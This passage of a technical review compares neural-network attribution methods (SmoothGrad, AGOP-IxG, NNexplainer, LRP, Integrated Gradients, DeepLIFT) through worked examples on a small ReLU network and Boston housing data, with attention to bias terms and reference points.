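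|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | (2, 2, 0) |
| 0.5 | 100% | 21% | (1.79, 2.41, 0.21) |
| 1 | 98% | 34% | (1.62, 2.65, 0.34) |

The second unit now lowers the entry for x1 and raises those for x2 and x3. The size of these changes depends on σ, which the analyst chooses. With extremely large σ, each unit is active in half of the copies, and the average for any row approaches (0.5, 2, 0.5), which is half the connection weights (1, 4, 1).

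*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that SmoothGrad's average estimates the gradient of a slightly different, blurred network rather than that of the original. The blurred network's output at each point is a weighted average of the original outputs around it. Averaging more noisy copies of the input makes the estimate more accurate, but only a smaller σ brings the blurred network closer to the original.

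For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of input values and find little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the results by eye, which is not possible in the same way for a list of 13 housing features. Tables also need a suitable σ for each column, since noise of 1 is negligible for an income in euros but as large as the entire range of a proportion. In one-hot columns, noise produces impossible values, such as an applicant with 0.3 for one district and 0.8 for another. In the simulation with 20 features, SmoothGrad separated relevant from irrelevant categorical features less well than the plain gradient, which Koenen and Wright attribute to excessive smoothing.

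Smoothing helps only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input to where the gradient differs. In the flat-region example, x = 2 is one unit past the bend at x = 1. With σ = 0.1, practically no copy falls below 1, so the averaged gradient remains zero.

The result is still a sensitivity. With σ = 1, multiplying it by the row's values gives about (4.87, 2.65, 0). These add up to 7.52, while the prediction is 6 and plain gradient times input adds up to 8. x3 gets zero because its value is zero.

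### AGOP-IxG: filtering with the training gradients

SmoothGrad uses gradients from artificial rows near the one to explain. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, uses gradients from the real training rows instead. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, and IxG for input times gradient. The outer product of a gradient with itself is a square table of all the products of its entries, so it records which features the network responds to together. The method standardises the features first and then proceeds as follows:

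1. For each training row, compute the gradient g_i of the logit of the predicted class.
2. Average the outer products of these gradients: M = (1/n)·Σ g_i·g_iᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of M. Each is a direction, or fixed combination of features, and its eigenvalue is the average squared size of the gradients along that direction.
4. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest, and rebuild the matrix from these alone. Call it M_K.
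5. For the row to explain, compute the gradient g and multiply it by M_K.
6. Multiply each entry by the feature's distance from its training mean.
7. Take absolute values and divide them by their total.

Steps 1 to 4 are necessary only once per model. After that, each explanation needs one gradient and a few multiplications.

For the example network, the score is the output itself and the features stay in their original units. If both units are active in half of the training rows and only the first is active in the other half, then half of the training gradients are (1, 4, 1) and half are (2, 2, 0). M then has eigenvalues of about 12.1, 0.9 and 0. Step 4 discards only the zero eigenvalue, so M_K equals M.

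| Step | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the row | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| After multiplying by M_K | 13 | 28 | 5 | |
| Distance from the mean | 2 | −1 | −1 | |
| Product | 26 | −28 | −5 | −7 |
| Final share, rounded | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 1 |

In the second line, multiplying by M weights each training gradient by its dot product with the row's own gradient (the sum of the products of matching entries) and averages the results. The dot products are 10 for (1, 4, 1) and 8 for (2, 2, 0), so the average is half of 10·(1, 4, 1) + 8·(2, 2, 0), which is (13, 28, 5). The filter therefore mixes the gradients of other rows into this one, which gives x3 a share even though it has no effect near this row.

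A companion paper on images, *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026), uses only the diagonal of M. It multiplies each gradient entry by the square root of that feature's diagonal value, divided by the largest such square root. This turns (2, 2, 0) into (1, 2, 0). This scaling can shrink a feature's attribution but cannot move attribution from one feature to another, so x3 stays at zero.

### What the filter assumes and gives up

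Katakam assumes that directions with large eigenvalues reflect consistent behaviour of the network, while directions with small ones are mostly noise. This is plausible for a pure-noise feature, and AGOP-IxG ranked features better than SHAP and LIME on Katakam's three artificial datasets. The assumption is riskier for a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people.

Suppose the example network has a fourth feature, a code for a rare disease, with a gradient of 1 in one training row out of 200 and 0 in the rest. In that row, the full gradient is (2, 2, 0, 1), so the network is half as sensitive to the code as to x2. After filtering, the code's entry is about 0.04, compared with 28 for x2, so the disease would be almost absent from that patient's explanation.

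Most of that reduction comes from multiplying by the eigenvalues, which shrinks the weaker directions even when Step 4 keeps them. This multiplication may also explain most of the method's performance more generally. Katakam attributes the small shares of irrelevant features to the removal of weak directions, but of 20 directions, the filter kept 2 on the linear dataset, 12 on the second and 19 on the third, which contains interactions between features. Removing a single direction can hardly explain much of the result on the third dataset.

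Filtering also gives up completeness. The products in the table add up to −7, but the row's prediction minus the average row's prediction is −2. The products also aren't in the units of the output. If the network's output doubled, the row's gradient would double and M would quadruple, so the products would be eight times as large. Dividing by the total in Step 7 makes the shares add up to 1, whatever the prediction.

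Step 7 also removes the signs. In the example, x1 has a product of +26 and x2 has a product of −28, but their final shares are 0.44 and 0.47, both positive. Katakam suggests attaching such explanations to every refused credit application as reason codes, but an applicant cannot tell from the final shares which entries lowered her score.

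## The exact linear formula of a ReLU network and its bias terms

Oh's first premise is that the output at a given row is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a ReLU network, the output is a weighted sum plus a constant. The row determines which units are active, and the remaining operations are only multiplication and addition, so a short derivation gives both the weights and the constant.

Take a network with one hidden layer. W1 holds the hidden layer's weights and b1 its bias terms, and W2 and b2 are the weights and bias of the output. D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is active at row x and a 0 for each inactive one. The output is then

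f(x) = W2·D(x)·(W1·x + b1) + b2

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that contain x gives

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

where w(x) = W2·D(x)·W1 and b(x) = W2·D(x)·b1 + b2. Each further layer adds another matrix of weights and another D, and the same steps still work.

A very small change to the row leaves D(x) as it was, unless some unit's sum is exactly zero. The output therefore changes at the rates listed in w(x), which means that w(x) is the gradient. The example network has four such formulas, one for each combination of active units:

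| Active units | Condition on the row | w(x) | b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x1 + x2 > 1 and 2·x2 + x3 > x1 | (1, 4, 1) | −2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 > 1 and 2·x2 + x3 < x1 | (2, 2, 0) | −2 |
| Second only | x1 + x2 < 1 and 2·x2 + x3 > x1 | (−1, 2, 1) | 0 |
| Neither | x1 + x2 < 1 and 2·x2 + x3 < x1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The row (3, 1, 0) meets the second condition, so the network's output is exactly 2·3 + 2·1 + 0·0 − 2 = 6. The average row, (1, 2, 1), meets the first, so its output is exactly 1·1 + 4·2 + 1·1 − 2 = 8.

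### Why the weight and gradient methods agree

NNexplainer, LRP-0 and gradient times input all gave (6, 2, 0) for the example row. The first two compute the same sum over paths from the feature to the output, and Ancona and colleagues show that gradient times input has this form too. The methods differ only in the factor they use for each unit on a path.

Let h be the unit's non-linear function and z its weighted sum. The gradient uses the slope of h at z, by the chain rule of calculus. LRP-0 and NNexplainer use the transformation rate, which is the ratio h(z)/z. Whether the methods agree depends on whether the ratio equals the slope:

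| Function | z | Ratio h(z)/z | Slope at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any positive number | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | any negative number | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU with constant 0.1 | any negative number | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |
| Softplus | −0.01 | −68.8 | 0.50 |

For ReLU, the two columns are identical at every z except exactly 0, where ReLU's slope is undefined. Each path therefore has the same product under all three methods. The sums over paths are then also equal, however many layers the network has, so the three methods return the same list.

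Shrikumar and colleagues proved the same result for LRP in 2016 by following the fractions backwards. An active ReLU unit's output equals its weighted sum, so the two cancel at every layer, leaving only the feature's value and the weights on active paths. The proof explicitly assumes that the weighted sum includes the bias term, because the cancellation requires it.

The paper claims too broadly that the result holds for all piecewise linear functions, meaning functions made of straight pieces. A capped ReLU, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, is one such function, but at z = 2 the ratio of its output to its input is 0.5 while its slope is 0. If z comes from a single input with a weight of 1, LRP-0 assigns that input the whole output of 1, while gradient times input assigns it 0. The proof works only if each piece lies on a line through the origin, which is true of ReLU and leaky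 ReLU but not of the capped version.

Oh's housing network uses leaky ReLU, so the proof covers it. Suppose the example network multiplies negative sums by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. The second unit's sum of −1 becomes −0.1, and the prediction falls from 6 to 5.9. The gradient is now 2·(1, 1, 0) + 0.1·(−1, 2, 1) = (1.9, 2.2, 0.1), and multiplying it by the row's values gives (5.7, 2.2, 0). NNexplainer adds the first unit's (6, 2, 0) to 0.1 times the second unit's (−3, 2, 0) and gets the same result. These attributions sum to 7.9, again 2 more than the prediction.

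With leaky ReLU, each contribution is the gradient times the feature's value. If the gradient at a row is close to zero, the contributions are too, unless the values are very large. This equivalence limits Oh's claim that, because the contributions depend on the outputs of the hidden layers, interruptions such as the "vanishing gradient" don't occur during the calculation.

Running NNexplainer or LRP-0 on a ReLU network takes only one call to the usual gradient function and one multiplication, so it requires no special software. For other non-linear functions, Ancona and colleagues give five lines of code that replace the slope with the ratio of output to input, so that the same gradient function returns LRP attributions.

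### What breaks with sigmoid and softplus

If a smooth activation function h satisfies h(0) = 0, as tanh does, the ratio h(z)/z is its average slope between 0 and z. The ratio approaches the slope at zero as z shrinks, so it can't become arbitrarily large. LRP-0 and gradient times input still disagree on a tanh network, since LRP-0 uses this ratio where gradient times input uses the slope at z. At z = 2, the ratio is almost seven times the slope, because tanh is steep near zero but has nearly levelled off by then. Both values are correct, but the slope measures the effect of a small change from z = 2, while the ratio measures the average effect of moving from 0 to 2.

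Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of ReLU that returns 0.69 at z = 0. The ratio of its output to its input therefore becomes huge near zero, positive when z is above zero and negative when z is below, as the sigmoid's does.

Ancona and colleagues tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers with four non-linear functions. With sigmoid and softplus, LRP concentrated its attributions on a few pixels and failed to produce meaningful results. They suspect that the ratio causes this, since only the small number that the ε-rule adds to the denominator limits its size. Gradient times input doesn't have this problem, because neither function's slope ever exceeds 1.

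Networks with smooth activation functions lack an exact linear formula. The gradient at a row defines a tangent that matches the network exactly at that row but only approximately nearby, whereas the formula for a ReLU network is exact for every row with the same active units.

### The part that belongs to no feature

For the example row, the terms sum to 8 and the prediction is 6, so b(x) is −2. This is the first unit's bias of −1 multiplied by its output weight of 2. Oh's first premise holds only if b(x) is zero.

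The constant β0 in a linear model is the same for every row, but b(x) varies between rows because the bias of an inactive unit contributes nothing to it. In the example network, b(x) is −2 for some rows and 0 for others, depending on their feature values. It can be called "the part that belongs to no feature" only for a fixed set of active units, because across rows it depends on all the features that help to switch units on or off.

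The bias term b(x) can also make up most of the prediction. In the flat-region network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), b(x) is 1 at x = 2, which is the entire output. Gradient times input returns zero for this row, which is therefore the correct value for the input's term in the formula.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, measured how much b(x) matters in practice. They trained image classifiers normally, then made predictions from one part of the linear formula at a time. They also trained versions without bias terms. CIFAR10 and FMNIST (pictures of clothing) have 10 classes each, and CIFAR100 has 100. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

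| Dataset | Whole formula | w(x)·x only | b(x) only | Trained without bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| FMNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR10, ignoring b(x) lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points. b(x) alone identifies the correct class in 62% of the images, compared with 10% for random guessing. This is possible only because the image determines which units are active, and therefore which bias terms enter the sum. At least in image networks, then, a list of w_i·x_i terms can omit information that decided the classification. The same measurement would be simple to make on tabular networks, since it needs only the prediction and the gradient.

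### Ways of handling the bias

The simplest way to handle the remainder is to report it as a separate entry. For the example row, an analyst would list 6 for x1, 2 for x2, 0 for x3 and −2 for "bias", which add up to the prediction. However, the bias entry may be large and is hard to explain to an applicant.

FullGrad (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) refines this by giving each unit's bias its own entry, equal to the bias times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. In the example network, the entries are −1·2 = −2 for the first unit and 0 for the second. In image networks, many hidden units correspond to a position in the picture, so FullGrad can draw their entries there. A hidden unit in a feed-forward network on a table combines many columns and has no position among them, so there is no obvious column to assign its entry to.

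Srinivas and Fleuret also explain why the problem has no perfect solution. With p features, the local formula contains p weights and one constant, or p + 1 numbers in total. A list with one number per feature cannot in general preserve all of them, so it can't both be complete and depend only on the formula.

A second treatment divides the bias among the features in proportion to their terms. In the first unit of the example network, the terms 3 and 1 add up to 4, but the bias lowers the output to 3. Multiplying both terms by 3/4 and then by the output weight of 2 gives (4.5, 1.5, 0), which adds up to 6. LRP-0 gives the same result if its denominators leave out the bias. If they include it, the bias gets its own share of the total and the features keep 6 and 2.

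Proportional sharing seems fair when all the terms have the same sign, but it can produce meaningless attributions when they nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has terms of 3 and −3.1 and a bias of 1. The terms add up to −0.1 and the output is 0.9, so proportional sharing multiplies each term by −9. The first feature gets −27 and the second gets +27.9. Both signs are wrong, and the attributions are about thirty times the size of the output. If the terms add up to exactly zero, no proportional split exists.

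The attributions also depend on whether the analyst shares the bias unit by unit or once at the end. At the average row, the formula's terms are (1, 8, 1) and the prediction is 8. Scaling all three terms to sum to 8 gives (0.8, 6.4, 0.8), but sharing the bias within the first unit, where it arises, gives (0.33, 6.67, 1).

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the bias by a separate rule, in a method they call bias backpropagation. It works as follows:

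1. Start with the bias of the output.
2. Distribute it among the units of the layer below, using a set of shares that add up to 1.
3. Add the effect that each of those units' own bias has on the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the features.

The features' amounts then add up to b(x) exactly. Together with the terms w_i·x_i, they give a complete list. The method depends on the shares, for which the paper offers three options. The first treats the bias as a correction. If a unit's bias is negative, its positive terms were presumably too large, so the largest positive terms should bear most of it. The share of input i is

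e^(s_i/T) / Σ_k e^(s_k/T)

where s_i is the input's weight times its value if the bias is negative, and minus that product if the bias is positive. T is a constant called the temperature, which the experiments set to 1. Inputs whose term is zero receive nothing.

For the example row, s is 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, which gives shares of 88% and 12%. Of the −2, x1 receives −1.76 and x2 receives −0.24. Adding these to 6 and 2 gives the third line of this table:

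| Treatment of the bias | x1 | x2 | x3 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the remainder | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Share in proportion | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues' first option, T = 1 | 4.24 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with T = 10 | 4.90 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning behind the correction is plausible but not compelling, and the result depends on the temperature and on how the network's weights are stored, neither of which affects the predictions. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias of the first unit and halving its output weight leaves the prediction unchanged for every row. But the terms inside the unit become 6 and 2, the shares become 98% and 2%, and the attributions change to (4.04, 1.96, 0). Proportional sharing gives the same attributions before and after this change. Only the remainder b(x) is always the same for two networks with the same outputs,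 because their gradients are also the same.

Wang and colleagues compared the pixels their method highlights most with those highlighted most by a gradient method. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 55% to 59% of the top pixels differed, depending on the option. They also used the attributions to choose which pixels to change to turn one handwritten digit into another, and their method performed about as well as Integrated Gradients. The first result shows that the bias attributions differ from the gradient's. The second is stronger support for the method because it measures the network's response, but neither tests whether a particular share of the bias belongs to a particular input.

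### Training without bias terms

The last treatment avoids the question by training a network without bias terms, so that b(x) is always zero. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing the bias terms lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets and by 0.6 on FMNIST. Those networks classify images, and the loss of accuracy may be different on tabular data.

Omitting bias terms restricts a ReLU network to functions that satisfy f(c·x) = c·f(x) for every positive number c, so doubling every feature doubles the output. The bias-free example network returns 8 for (3, 1, 0) and 16 for (6, 2, 0). Wang and colleagues describe this restriction geometrically: without bias terms, the regions in which the formula stays the same are cones that meet at the zero row, whereas bias terms allow more general shapes.

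Without bias terms, the network must also return 0 when every feature is 0. Standardising the columns sets each column's average to 0, so the network would predict a price of zero for a house with average values in every column. Subtracting the average price from the target before training would fix this case. Adding a column that always contains 1 would fix it more generally, but the weights on that column would be bias terms.

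### How NNexplainer's contributions come to match the prediction

Oh's published contributions for the housing row add up to the prediction, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network had no bias terms. The article doesn't state whether it had any, and no referee asked about them in the reviews PeerJ Computer Science published.

The first possibility is that the network had no bias terms. The contributions then equal gradient times input exactly, so the remainder is zero and Oh's first premise holds for this network. Keras, which Oh used, adds bias terms to standard layers by default, so Oh would have had to switch them off.

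The second is that the network had bias terms and the transformation rate absorbed them. The algorithm divides each layer's outputs by its weighted sums. If the outputs come from the full network but the sums come from the weights alone, the rate includes the effect of the bias. For the example row, the first unit's rate is 3/4 instead of 1, and the result is (4.5, 1.5, 0). The total matches the prediction at every layer, but this is proportional sharing, which can reverse signs.

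A third possibility, that the algorithm ignored existing bias terms in both the outputs and the sums, does not fit the housing row unless the bias terms had almost no effect there. The contributions would add up to the output of a bias-free copy of the network, not to the prediction. For the example row, the total would be 8 and the prediction 6, whereas in the housing row the two match. Anyone with the trained network could decide between the other two possibilities by running it on a row with the minimum in every column. Scaling turns that row into zeros, and a network without bias terms must return exactly 0 for it.

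Whether the network has bias terms affects how to read the +$20,610 contribution of b, the column based on the share of Black residents. This column is close to its maximum in most rows of the Boston data, so after scaling it is close to 1 and behaves almost like a constant. If the network has no bias terms, training may have put a large weight on b to replace the missing constant. Oh's SHAP plot shows an average prediction of 23.177, or about $23,200, which is not far from b's contribution.

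The large weight would still describe how the network responds to b, but it would come partly from the decision to leave out bias terms and not from a pattern in housing values. Retraining the network with bias terms and comparing the weights on b would test this conjecture.

### Reading the formula region by region

Some methods present the linear formula itself instead of turning it into a list of contributions. OpenBox (Chu et al., 2018) converts a network with piecewise linear units into an equivalent set of linear classifiers, one for each region of rows that share the same active units. It explains a row's prediction with the weights of its region's classifier and the inequalities that define the region's boundaries. All rows in a region get the same weights, and the method uses no sampling or approximation.

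For the example row, such an explanation would be that the prediction is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 as long as x1 + x2 exceeds 1 and x1 exceeds 2·x2 + x3. The second inequality is useful because it shows how far the formula can be trusted. It also includes x3, which has a zero in every list so far. x3 has a weight of 0 in this region, but raising it far enough moves the row into another region, where its weight is 1.

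Sudjianto and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to tabular data in Aletheia, a software toolkit. It groups the training rows into regions by their active units and shows each region's linear formula and number of rows. An analyst can look for weak regions, such as those with a single training row or only one class. The toolkit can also merge regions with similar formulas into a simpler model.

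The number of regions limits both methods. A network with 13 input features and one hidden layer of 100 units can have up to about 8 quadrillion regions, and adding layers can multiply that number. A complete catalogue is therefore feasible only for small networks, and in practice an analyst looks only at regions that contain data. Even then, a table of 10,000 rows may be spread over thousands of regions. The formula for a region with one row describes the network exactly, but a single row is hardly enough to check whether 13 weights make sense.

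Neighbouring regions can have very different formulas. When a unit switches on, w(x) changes by the unit's weights multiplied by its effect on the output, and b(x) changes by its bias multiplied by the same number. At the boundary, the unit's weighted sum plus bias is zero, so these changes cancel and the prediction doesn't jump. The individual changes can still be large, even for two rows close together on either side of the boundary, because their size depends on the weights and not on the distance between the rows.

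Correlated columns can make this worse. Suppose a network contains the unit ReLU(100·x1 − 100·x2), where x1 and x2 are nearly equal in most rows. At x1 = 5.001 and x2 = 5, the unit returns 0.1, and its terms are +500.1 for x1 and −500 for x2. At x1 = 4.999, it returns 0 and both terms are 0. An exact formula would therefore assign two large opposing contributions to one applicant and none to a nearly identical applicant. The large amounts that cancel in Oh's housing row could have a similar cause, but the article doesn't give the weights needed to check.

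### Networks that output their own weights

If the weights of an ordinary network change too abruptly, another option is to train a different kind of network whose weights are part of its design. Richman and Wüthrich's LocalGLMnet, which comes from insurance mathematics, starts from a generalised linear model, a standard actuarial tool, and lets a network choose the coefficients for each row:

g(prediction) = β0 + β1(x)·x1 + … + βp(x)·xp

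Here g is a fixed function, such as the logarithm when the model predicts numbers of insurance claims. The network takes the row as input and returns the p coefficients instead of the prediction. The model then multiplies each coefficient by its feature's value and adds the products to β0. Because β0 is the same for every row, the leftover is a constant, as in a linear model. The coefficients can vary smoothly if the network uses smooth functions.

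An actuary can plot β_i(x) over the dataset. If it is nearly the same everywhere, the feature has a linear effect. Richman and Wüthrich judge whether a coefficient near zero is just noise by adding a column of random numbers and measuring how far that column's coefficient varies from zero. A feature whose coefficient mostly stays within that range is a candidate for removal.

The coefficients look like w(x), but they aren't the gradient. Changing x_i also changes the coefficients of other features, so the rate at which the right-hand side of the formula changes is

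β_i(x) + Σ_j x_j·∂β_j/∂x_i

Because of this extra sum, models with identical predictions and gradients can give different attributions. Suppose the correct prediction is x1·x2 and the row is (3, 1). The coefficients (x2, 0), (0, x1) and (x2/2, x1/2) all give the correct prediction for every row. For this row the prediction is 3, which they attribute as (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), while the gradient is (1, 3) in all three cases. These models fit the data equally well, so which split the user sees depends on the details of training. In an ordinary ReLU network, by contrast, the function determines w(x) and b(x) completely.

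*Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (Kadra and colleagues, 2024) follows a similar plan. "Mesomorphic" here means both deep and linear. A deep network takes the row as input and generates the weights of a linear model, which makes the prediction for that row alone. Kadra and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading classifiers for tables and better than that of earlier models that were explainable by design. On artificial data, they found the generated weights competitive with the output of established explanation methods. If these results hold more widely, a user can have the linear formula with little loss of accuracy, but only by training a new model, since the method does not explain a network already in use.

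Training also includes a penalty on the absolute size of the generated weights, which keeps the explanations short. The penalty also helps to choose among equivalent splits, but not necessarily the way a user would want. For the row (3, 1) and the target x1·x2, the weights have to satisfy 3·w1 + 1·w2 = 3. The solution with the smallest total absolute weight is w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, which gives x1 all the credit. If the analyst records x1 in thousands, its value becomes 0.003, and the smallest solution is w1 = 0 and w2 = 3. All the credit now goes to x2, although neither the row nor the prediction has changed. Standardising the columns removes the dependence on units, but the penalty then favours whichever feature is furthest from its average.

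## Choosing a reference point, a scale and a coding for categories

Oh's third premise is that zero is the right reference point. Any method that multiplies weights or gradients by inputs measures each feature relative to the value that becomes zero in the network's input, which depends on how the analyst prepared the column. Zero keeps its original meaning if the analyst leaves the column unchanged or divides it by its largest absolute value. Scaling to a range of 0 to 1 turns the lowest value in the training data into zero. Standardising, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, turns the mean into zero.

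### Moving zero in the example network

Suppose the analyst centres the example network's columns by subtracting the average row, (1, 2, 1). The new features are u1 = x1 − 1, u2 = x2 − 2 and u3 = x3 − 1, and substituting them into the formula gives

f = 2·ReLU(u1 + u2 + 2) + ReLU(2·u2 + u3 − u1 + 4)

This is the same function as before, with the same weights but different bias terms. The row (3, 1, 0) becomes (2, −1, −1), and its prediction is still 6 and its gradient still (2, 2, 0). But gradient times input changes from (6, 2, 0) to (2·2, −1·2, −1·0) = (4, −2, 0), so the share of x2 changes sign.

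The table also includes a third version, scaled to between 0 and 1, for a training set whose column minima are 0, 1 and 0.

| Preparation of the columns | x1 | x2 | x3 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Scaled to 0–1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised | 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

The shares in every line add up to 6. Each share is the gradient multiplied by x_i − c_i, where c_i is the original value that the preparation turned into zero. As long as the network computes the same function, only the subtraction affects the shares, because dividing by the range or the standard deviation cancels out, as a change of units does in a linear model. In practice, an analyst who changes the scaling also retrains the network, which may change the function as well.

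### Why lstat changes sign

Oh's comparison of NNexplainer with SHAP for the Boston housing row contains two such sign changes. SHAP divides the difference between the prediction (29.06) and an average prediction (23.177) among the features, so its shares add up to about 5.9 instead of 29.06.

| Feature | Value in the row | NNexplainer | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| lstat, % of "lower status" residents | 7.53 | −8.56 | +2.14 |
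| indus, share of non-retail business land | 2.18 | +0.54 | −1.02 |

Oh warns that the numbers have different meanings but does not discuss the signs. The reference point can explain both. In the Boston data, lstat has a minimum of about 1.7 and a mean of about 12.7, so this area has more poor residents than the lowest area and fewer than the average one. If the network's output falls as lstat rises, the area's lstat lowers its predicted value relative to the minimum and raises it relative to the mean. The pattern for indus (minimum about 0.5, mean about 11.1) is the same with the signs reversed.

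A rough calculation supports this. Assuming the network has no bias terms, NNexplainer's −8.56 is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the minimum, 5.8 points, so the gradient is about −1.48 per point. Multiplying this by the distance from the mean, −5.1 points, gives +7.6. The same calculation for indus gives −2.8. Both signs now match SHAP's, but the values are about three times as large as SHAP's. A difference is expected because the gradient can change between this row and the average, and SHAP does not assume that it is constant.

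Both answers can therefore be right. A valuer who asks why this area is worth more than most would want lstat's positive share. Few people would ask for the comparison behind NNexplainer's negative share, which is with an area that has the lowest value in every column, including the fewest rooms, the least crime and the fewest poor residents.

### Integrated Gradients

Multiplying the gradient by the distance from the average row corrects the starting point but not the total. The shares (4, −2, 0) add up to +2 instead of −2 because the second unit switches off between the average row and the row being explained, so the gradient at the row being explained doesn't include that unit's effect.

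Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, collects the gradient along the whole way. It draws a straight line from the reference point x′ to the row x and averages the gradient over it:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the row. For the example row and the average row, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

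1. The points on the line are (1 + 2α, 2 − α, 1 − α).
2. The first unit's sum is 2 + α, so this unit is active all the way.
3. The second unit's sum is 4 − 5α, so it switches off at α = 0.8.
4. The gradient is (1, 4, 1) for the first 80% of the line and (2, 2, 0) for the rest, which averages (1.2, 3.6, 0.8).
5. Multiplying by the differences (2, −1, −1) gives (2.4, −3.6, −0.8).

The shares add up to −2, which is the total change in the output, 6 − 8. This is because, at each point on the line, multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching difference and adding the products gives the rate at which the output changes. Adding up this rate over the whole line gives the total change.

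The method also handles the flat region of the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the interval and 0 over the second, so x receives 2·0.5 = 1, the whole rise in the output. The bias terms leave no remainder because the output at the reference point already includes them. The part of the prediction assigned to no feature is now 8, the output for the average row, which is easier to explain to an applicant than a sum of bias terms.

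Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Katakam uses 50 and takes the gradient at the end of each. For the example row, the second unit would be active in 39 of the 50 steps instead of 80% of the line, and the shares would be (2.44, −3.56, −0.78), which add up to −1.90. The gap of 0.10 comes from the coarseness of the steps, and an analyst can add steps until it is small enough. For a classifier, Katakam fixes the class to the network's prediction for the row. Otherwise the explained score could switch to another class partway along the line, and the shares would no longer add up.

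### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT gets by without the line. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network twice, on the row and on the reference, and compare every unit's values in the two runs. Under the Rescale rule, each hidden unit j receives a multiplier

m_j = (h(z_j) − h(z′_j)) / (z_j − z′_j)

where h is the non-linear function, z_j the unit's weighted sum (with its bias) for the row and z′_j the sum for the reference. The multiplier takes the place of the slope, and a chain rule like the one for gradients combines multipliers and weights across the layers. With one hidden layer, the result is

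φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · Σ_j w_ij·m_j·v_j

where v_j is the unit's weight in the output. If z_j and z′_j are nearly equal, the software uses the gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, average row → row to explain | 2 → 3 | 4 → −1 |
| Output | 2 → 3 | 4 → 0 |
| Multiplier | 1/1 = 1 | −4/−5 = 0.8 |

For x1 this gives (3 − 1)·(1·1·2 − 1·0.8·1) = 2.4. The other two shares are −3.6 and −0.8, so the result is the same as with Integrated Gradients.

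A unit's bias cancels in z_j − z′_j, so DeepLIFT assigns nothing to bias terms. Its shares also change smoothly when a unit switches. When x1 rises from 1.99 to 2.01 with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, gradient times input raises the share of x1 from 1.99 to 4.02. DeepLIFT, with the average row as its reference, raises it from 0.99 to 1.01.

NNexplainer is a special case of both methods. In a ReLU or leaky ReLU network without bias terms and with any number of layers, every unit's sum grows in proportion as the inputs scale up from zero. No sum changes sign, so the gradient stays constant, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT from zero both equal gradient times input. If Oh's housing network has no bias terms, its published contributions are Integrated Gradients with the row of column minima as the reference point. The third premise is therefore a setting the user can change.

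### When the two methods part

With one hidden layer and an output that is a plain weighted sum, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule always agree. As α goes from 0 to 1, each hidden unit's sum moves at a constant rate from z′_j to z_j. The average slope of h along this path is therefore the change in h divided by the change in the sum, which is m_j. The argument holds for tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU.

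A second hidden layer breaks it. Suppose another ReLU unit follows the example network and returns only the amount by which its output exceeds 7:

F(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 7)

F is 1 for the average row and 0 for the row to explain. On the line between them, f falls below 7 at α = 1/3, and the new unit is inactive from then on. The gradient is therefore (1, 4, 1) for the first third of the line and zero after that, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.67, −1.33, −0.33). DeepLIFT gives the new unit a multiplier of −1/−2 = 0.5, which halves the earlier shares to (1.2, −1.8, −0.4). Both sets of attributions add up to −1.

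The results differ because Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes in the two layers, while DeepLIFT averages each layer separately and then multiplies. DeepLIFT still counts the second unit's switch at α = 0.8, although by then nothing from that unit reaches the output. In practice the gap may be modest. Koenen and Wright cite several comparisons in which the two methods behaved very similarly, as they did in Koenen and Wright's own example. An advantage of Integrated Gradients is that two networks with the same outputs get the same shares, because the method depends only on gradients. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass instead of 50.

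Neither split is sensible just because it adds up correctly. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of the minimum of two inputs, which a network can compute as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). If a lender caps loans at the lower of two limits, 3 and 1, both methods give all the credit to the lower limit when the reference is zero, although the cap depends on both limits. DeepLIFT's alternative RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative parts of a unit's sum separately, averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added, and gives each limit 0.5.

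### Averaging over many reference rows

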